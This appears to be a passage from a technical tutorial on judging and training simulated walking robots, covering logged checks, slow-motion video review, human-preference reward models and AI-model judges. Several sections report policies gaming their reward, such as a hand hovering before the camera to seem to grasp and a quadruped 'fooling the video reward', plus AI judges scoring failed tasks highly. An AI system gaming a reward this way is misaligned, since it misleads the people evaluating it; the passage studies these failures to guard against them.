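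Individual rollouts differ even at the same time step, so the comparison needs speed, falls and energy averaged over perhaps 30 rollouts at each setting. Shortening the time step also can't reveal a wrong friction value, a missing penalty or a block with the density of air, because these are equally wrong at any time step. Finding them requires reading the model file and trying another physics engine.

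### Using the log and the video together

Logged quantities make strange moments easier to find, but often aren't enough to explain them. A hundred full-length Walker2d rollouts contain 400,000 physics steps, too many to watch frame by frame. A program can compute every check on all of them and list the ten worst moments for each check. It can then use the saved states to render one second around each moment, at 500 frames per simulated second. The ten slow-motion clips for each check take less than three minutes to watch. Printing the physics-step number on each frame lets the viewer match it to the log.

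Suppose the log shows a planted foot moving at 0.5 meters per second. The foot could be skidding as it lands, pivoting during a turn, or dragging its toe when it should be in the air. The logged speed is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, and a viewer can tell the cases apart almost at once. Likewise, a jump in unexplained energy is much easier to understand if the clip shows a foot wedged below the floor just before the body shoots upward.

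Mixing in a few clips from ordinary moments helps, because a viewer who knows that a clip comes from the top of a list of suspicious moments will tend to find something wrong with it.

A viewer can also start the search with the video. If the right foot keeps slipping, the force ratios at those moments can show whether the policy is pushing too hard or the foot has less grip.

A learned score such as MotionCritic could be another way to choose clips of human-shaped bodies. The MotionCritic paper used the score to sort 1,190 recordings of real people, and the outliers at the bottom turned out to be faulty. But the paper warns against treating differences between scores as distances, so a 2-point gap doesn't necessarily mean the same difference in quality each time. MotionCritic also expects a standard human skeleton, so it can't score Walker2d or the Ant.

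### Where the measures mislead

None of the simple measures is a good substitute for viewers' judgments. On the MDM clips, *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* found that a measure of ground contact matched people's choices 72% of the time. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, matched 65%, acceleration 64%, and floor penetration 54%. The measures fall short because each covers only one kind of fault, so a clip with perfect foot contact can still have a badly twisted arm.

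Distance from a reference motion can be a poor predictor of how similar two motions look to people. In *Do We Measure What We Perceive?* (2022), Justice, Adkins and colleagues showed 62 people pairs of hand animations, one original and one altered, and asked them to rate how similar the two looked. The alterations included smoothing the finger movements, adding jitter, bending the joints by a constant angle, and freezing the fingers. The average distance between joint positions explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, distance between rotations explained 3%, and a comparison of angular velocities explained 15%.

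The low figure for position partly results from the study's design. Justice and colleagues matched smoothing, jitter and constant bends for position distance at each of three strengths, so position distance couldn't separate one kind of fault from another. Within each kind, greater distance seemed to go with greater perceived difference, though the slope was different for jitter. One fault can therefore look much worse than another at the same distance. For a policy that imitates a recording, tracking error is reasonable for comparing two amounts of jitter, but not for deciding whether jitter is worse than a stiff wrist.

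Averages can hide brief faults in these measures, as they do in the return. One violent reversal of the motors in an eight-second rollout barely affects the mean change in command, so the maximum and the worst tenth of a second belong in the log as well. Limits on recorded values can also hide faults. When the Ant stands evenly on its four feet, each foot carries about 2.2 newtons, but the force values in its observations are capped at 1. Standing quietly and slamming into the floor can therefore give the same reading, and only the engine's raw forces distinguish them.

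A Walker2d that stands still has almost no foot sliding, command change, asymmetry or extra penetration, and it passes the energy audit. The failure shows up only in its cost of transport, because the distance traveled is close to zero.

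## Using viewers' judgments, or a model's, as the training signal

In the methods covered so far, the viewer judges a policy after it has been trained on another reward. A researcher can also use the viewer's judgments as the reward. This is attractive for movements that people recognize easily but struggle to describe in a formula, such as a backflip. But training then selects for whatever convinces the viewer, so a good-looking clip becomes weaker evidence that the movement is good.

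Suppose one policy in 1,000 looks excellent on screen but has a serious fault that the viewer can't see. A researcher who checks one policy at random has a 0.1% chance of picking such a policy, but a training algorithm that tries thousands of variations and keeps those with the best ratings may well select one.

### From pairs of clips to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method that most later work builds on. For simulated bodies it has four steps, which run at the same time:

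1. The policy produces rollouts, and the program cuts clips of 1.5 seconds from them.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to give each moment a reward, so that the totals for the clips predict the person's choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and the improved policy supplies new clips.

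The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

P(viewer prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings and MotionCritic's loss work in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that viewers answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better.

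OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) trained a reward model on human comparisons of clips. With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated tasks. MuJoCo's one-legged Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The compared clips total only 45 minutes, so the reward model alone scored about 99% of the movement. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the resulting flip much less elegant, but they had given the feedback and judged the result themselves.

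Learning from preferences doesn't automatically favor natural movement, because viewers' answers depend on what they are told to judge. For the Walker, Christiano and colleagues told their paid viewers to prefer the clip in which the body's center moved to the right, and to break ties by its height. Those instructions leave out the gait, just as the Walker2d formula does. For the Ant, they told viewers to prefer an upright body, and the viewers' answers trained the policy better than artificial answers computed from the true reward.

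The method also leaves out whatever the viewer can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on large torques from their tasks because a person watching can't see torque. This made the comparison fair, but training no longer directly penalized the policy for using more force.

The timing of the feedback matters too. In one test, all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, using artificial answers. The reward model was therefore based only on clumsy early behavior, and training an agent with it sometimes led to bizarre results. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the rallies went on and on. Regular new comparisons let the viewer mark down such behavior once it appears.

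### The hand that seemed to grasp

New comparisons don't help if the viewer can't see the fault. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The people comparing clips approved of this behavior, and training reinforced it.

A single camera doesn't measure distance along its line of sight, so a hand hovering between the camera and an object can look much the same as a real grasp and earn the same reward. Hovering is probably also much easier to learn than closing fingers around something, so the policy can learn to do it without any notion of deceiving people. In an ordinary project, a hand would end up in that position only by chance.

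OpenAI responded by adding thick white lines to the scene so that viewers could judge depth. A second camera at a right angle would also have shown the gap between the fingers and the object, and a log of the contact force between them would have shown whether they touched, even without video.

### One leg or two

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) provides the best argument for using viewers' judgments in training. Under the standard hand-written reward, the Walker from the DeepMind Control Suite reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both. The viewers compared pairs of one-second clips, which came to less than seven minutes of footage.

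PEBBLE makes two changes to learn more from each comparison. Before viewers compare any clips, it rewards the policy for moving the body into unfamiliar positions, so the first clips show varied movement. Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the rewards for all past experience, so the policy can keep learning from old rollouts. With these changes, the Hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons.

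The one-legged walk was an ideal fault to correct with this method because anyone can see it within a second. But the evidence that the gait improved is informal. Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves and published frames and videos of the two gaits, without ratings from outside viewers.

Since these results, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has applied human feedback to the double backflip described earlier, and other groups have replaced the human viewer with an AI model.

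Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on preferences from a language model, GPT-5-mini. The model reads a sample of logged states from each rollout instead of watching video. Chen and colleagues argue that feedback from pictures is expensive and that single frames show little about dynamics. They ask the model for separate rankings on speed tracking, stability and smoothness, because a single overall ranking would force it to trade these off in an unknown way. They ask each question several times and use the majority answer.

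On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the resulting policies did as well as or better than ones trained with an expert's ten-term reward. However, the tests measured task success, scoring how closely the robot followed its commanded velocity. Chen and colleagues also set the weights of the three criteria by hand, giving smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. A model that reads logs can compare command changes too fast for any camera to capture, but none of the three criteria would penalize a harmless yet very odd leg movement.

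### How well do AI models judge movement?

An AI viewer would ease the sampling problem. In one project described below, reviewing a short clip with a vision-language model cost about two cents. At that price, reviewing the 299 clean clips needed to bound a failure rate below 1% would cost about $6, and the model could then review every rollout in the project. But reviewing more clips wouldn't help with a type of fault that the model never detects.

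In the Motion Turing Test, Li and colleagues asked two vision-language models to rate the same plain body models that people had rated from 0 to 5. They also trained smaller networks on the human ratings. The table gives each system's rank correlation with people's average ratings and its average error in points.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 0.16 | 1.31 |
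| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to reason step by step | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown six rated examples | 0.22 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, guided through posture, coordination and stability | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| MotionBERT, an existing motion network, retrained on the ratings | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| PTR-Net, a small network built for the task | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The other model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, gave constant scores, so its rank correlation is undefined. Gemini's correlation was well below the human raters' mean of about 0.55. PTR-Net leads partly because it learned from ratings by the same people. But it also came close on XPeng's IRON, a robot missing from its training data, predicting 4.25 against a human average of 4.36.

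Li and colleagues suggest using PTR-Net as a reward for training robots. Using it as the only reward would be risky, because the network's input leaves out the body's overall movement and rotation. If that removes all travel and tilt, a figure that walks on the spot would score the same as one that walks forward, and so would a figure lying on its back and moving its legs in the same way. The omission does little harm when the network rates recordings of people and robots performing ordinary actions, but a policy in training has many chances to discover and exploit it.

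In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a 2026 model), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and two versions of GPT-4o each score about 100 clips of MuJoCo's Humanoid for how good the movement looked. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with more joint acceleration, which means rougher movement. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, with 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treat large limb movements as a sign of confidence and small, smooth ones as stiffness. Stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026, and they may judge movement better.

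This may be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The clips came from two training methods, one of which produced rougher movement. If the models favored the rougher method's gait for some other reason, such as longer steps, the pooled correlation would look much the same.

A second experiment in the paper makes it less likely that the AI judge gives rough movement higher scores in general. Fu and colleagues trained humanoids to hold the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, with no penalty for rough leg movement. One set of these policies had 4.9 times the joint acceleration of the smoother policies it was compared with, yet the average scores were almost identical, at 5.01 and 4.92. The AI judge neither rewarded nor penalized the extra roughness. Both findings suggest that its scores are a poor way to detect jitter.

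Other errors are easier to recognize. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grip a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, gave the rollout five out of five. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can lead a model to give the same trajectory contradictory rewards. Researchers who use an AI viewer should therefore try several wordings of the question on the same clips before trusting the scores.

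### Training against an AI viewer

A flawed judge can still be useful for sorting clips, but it is more dangerous as a reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot had to assemble a nut, and a vision-language model judged from the images whether it had succeeded. The model often labeled the task complete too early. Over training, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task, so a plot of the model's verdicts alone would have suggested that the robot was learning.

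*Reinforcement Learning from Wild Animal Videos* had more success with a video classifier. The researchers trained it on 8,791 clips of animals to recognize four actions: keeping still, walking, running and jumping. They filmed a simulated four-legged robot and used the classifier's score for the requested action as the reward. The robot learned to stay in place, trot and jump, and the policy also worked on a real robot, although "walking" and "running" looked alike.

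The camera's limits carried over into training. It took a picture every five control steps, which is ten pictures per second at the real robot's rate of 50 control steps per second, too few to represent a tremor above 5 Hz. The camera also followed the robot, which made a lack of progress harder to see. After the researchers lowered the robot's basic posture, one policy moved only two legs and stayed in place, "fooling the video reward function", in the paper's words.

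Moving the camera changed what the robot learned. Average walking speed ranged from 46 centimeters per second forward with one camera position to 4 backward with another. The position that was worst for walking was among the better ones for running. Each position had only four seeds, and results varied widely between them, so the exact ranking isn't reliable, but the camera angle deserves as much care as a term in the reward.

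Besides using the classifier, the researchers limited torque, joint speed and acceleration, and the rate at which commands could change, none of which the camera measured. The classifier rewarded movement that looked like walking, and the limits on logged quantities ruled out many of the easy ways to imitate it. Without the rule on foot air time mentioned earlier, average walking speed fell from 23 to 5 centimeters per second.

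Fu and colleagues report that using GPT-4o's score without their smoothness corrections raised joint acceleration by 136%, but this is poor evidence that the policy learned movements that GPT-4o scores highly. GPT-4o scored only one 12-frame clip every 200,000 steps, and the program added the same bonus to every step until the next score. A score of 6 added 0.05 per step whatever the humanoid did. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such a bonus can increase the reward for staying up but can't directly reward a particular gait. In the complete system, removing GPT-4o's score had no measurable effect.

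### Programs that review rollouts and rewrite the reward

An AI model can also review the results of a finished training run and change the reward for the next one, instead of scoring each clip during training. Eureka, in which a language model writes reward code, does this using training statistics, without watching video. When Fu and colleagues trained the Humanoid with Eureka as a comparison, the figure moved its legs and collected the bonus for staying up, but it ended all 150 test rollouts within 3 millimeters of where it began. A person or model watching the rollouts would have noticed this within seconds. Fu and colleagues were running a rival to their own method, so the result may not show Eureka at its best.

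*Video2Reward* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added a visual comparison to this process. The program tracks the joints of a person or dog in a video and gives the joint paths to a language model, which writes several candidate rewards. After training a policy on each reward, the program picks the policy with the best task score and compares its joint paths with those in the video. It then gives the language model a similarity score for each joint, which the model uses to revise the reward.

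To see whether the comparison helped, Zeng and colleagues removed it from the feedback. The distance from the target motion was 20.4 without the comparison and 17.3 with it for a four-legged robot copying a dog's amble, and 60.1 without it and 28.1 with it for a second motion. (The paper's ablation table lists the second motion under the humanoid, but the figures match those given elsewhere for the four-legged robot's run.) We can't tell from these results whether people would find the new gait more natural, because the same kind of distance served as both the feedback and the test.

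*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to refine the reward for a simulated body driven by muscles. Over successive stages, the body goes from being unstable to walking with coordination. The paper scores walking by the distance covered in ten seconds, which doesn't measure naturalness either.

*Video2STL* (2026) uses the AI viewer less directly. GPT-5.6 watched a video of a dog on a treadmill and wrote 11 candidate rules about things such as when the feet touch and leave the ground. Ten could be computed from the simulator's state, and the researchers tested these on 50 rollouts of an existing trotting policy. They kept the four rules that the policy satisfied on at least 95% of the steps counted.

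In this design, the reward comes from the simulator's state, so a policy can't earn it by looking right from one camera angle. The screening also removed six rules that would often have penalized a competent trot, but it shows only that the remaining rules accept a good gait. To test whether they reject bad ones, a researcher could run them on deliberately faulty rollouts, such as one with a dragging foot.

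### What to keep out of training

Once a viewer's score has guided training, a high score from the same viewer is weak evidence that training worked. For example, suppose a policy's score is its true quality plus the viewer's error, and that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy picked at random has an expected error of 0, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies has an expected score of about 4.6, half of which is error in the policy's favor.

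A second viewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would give that policy about 2.3 on average, which is the right answer. If the two viewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both watch from the same camera, the second score would be about 3.4. The new check should therefore differ from the training signal in as many ways as possible. For a policy trained on side-view clips, that could mean:

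- clips from a front camera and a ground-level camera, with none of these views used in training
- raters who gave no feedback during training
- starting positions and seeds that the training process never used for comparisons
- at least one logged measure with no counterpart in the reward, such as the energy audit

When researchers leave a measure out of training, the policy gets no signal to improve on it. Limits that protect a robot's motors belong in training, even though this makes them less informative as tests. If a measure such as foot sliding goes into the reward, researchers can still check the result by replaying the policy in another physics engine.

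A reserved check also becomes less reliable the more it is used. If a researcher looks at the front-view clips, changes the reward, retrains, and repeats this 20 times, the final policy has been partly selected for how it looks from the front. Researchers usually address this by dividing the reserved clips and raters into two groups, using one during development and the other only when the final policy is ready.
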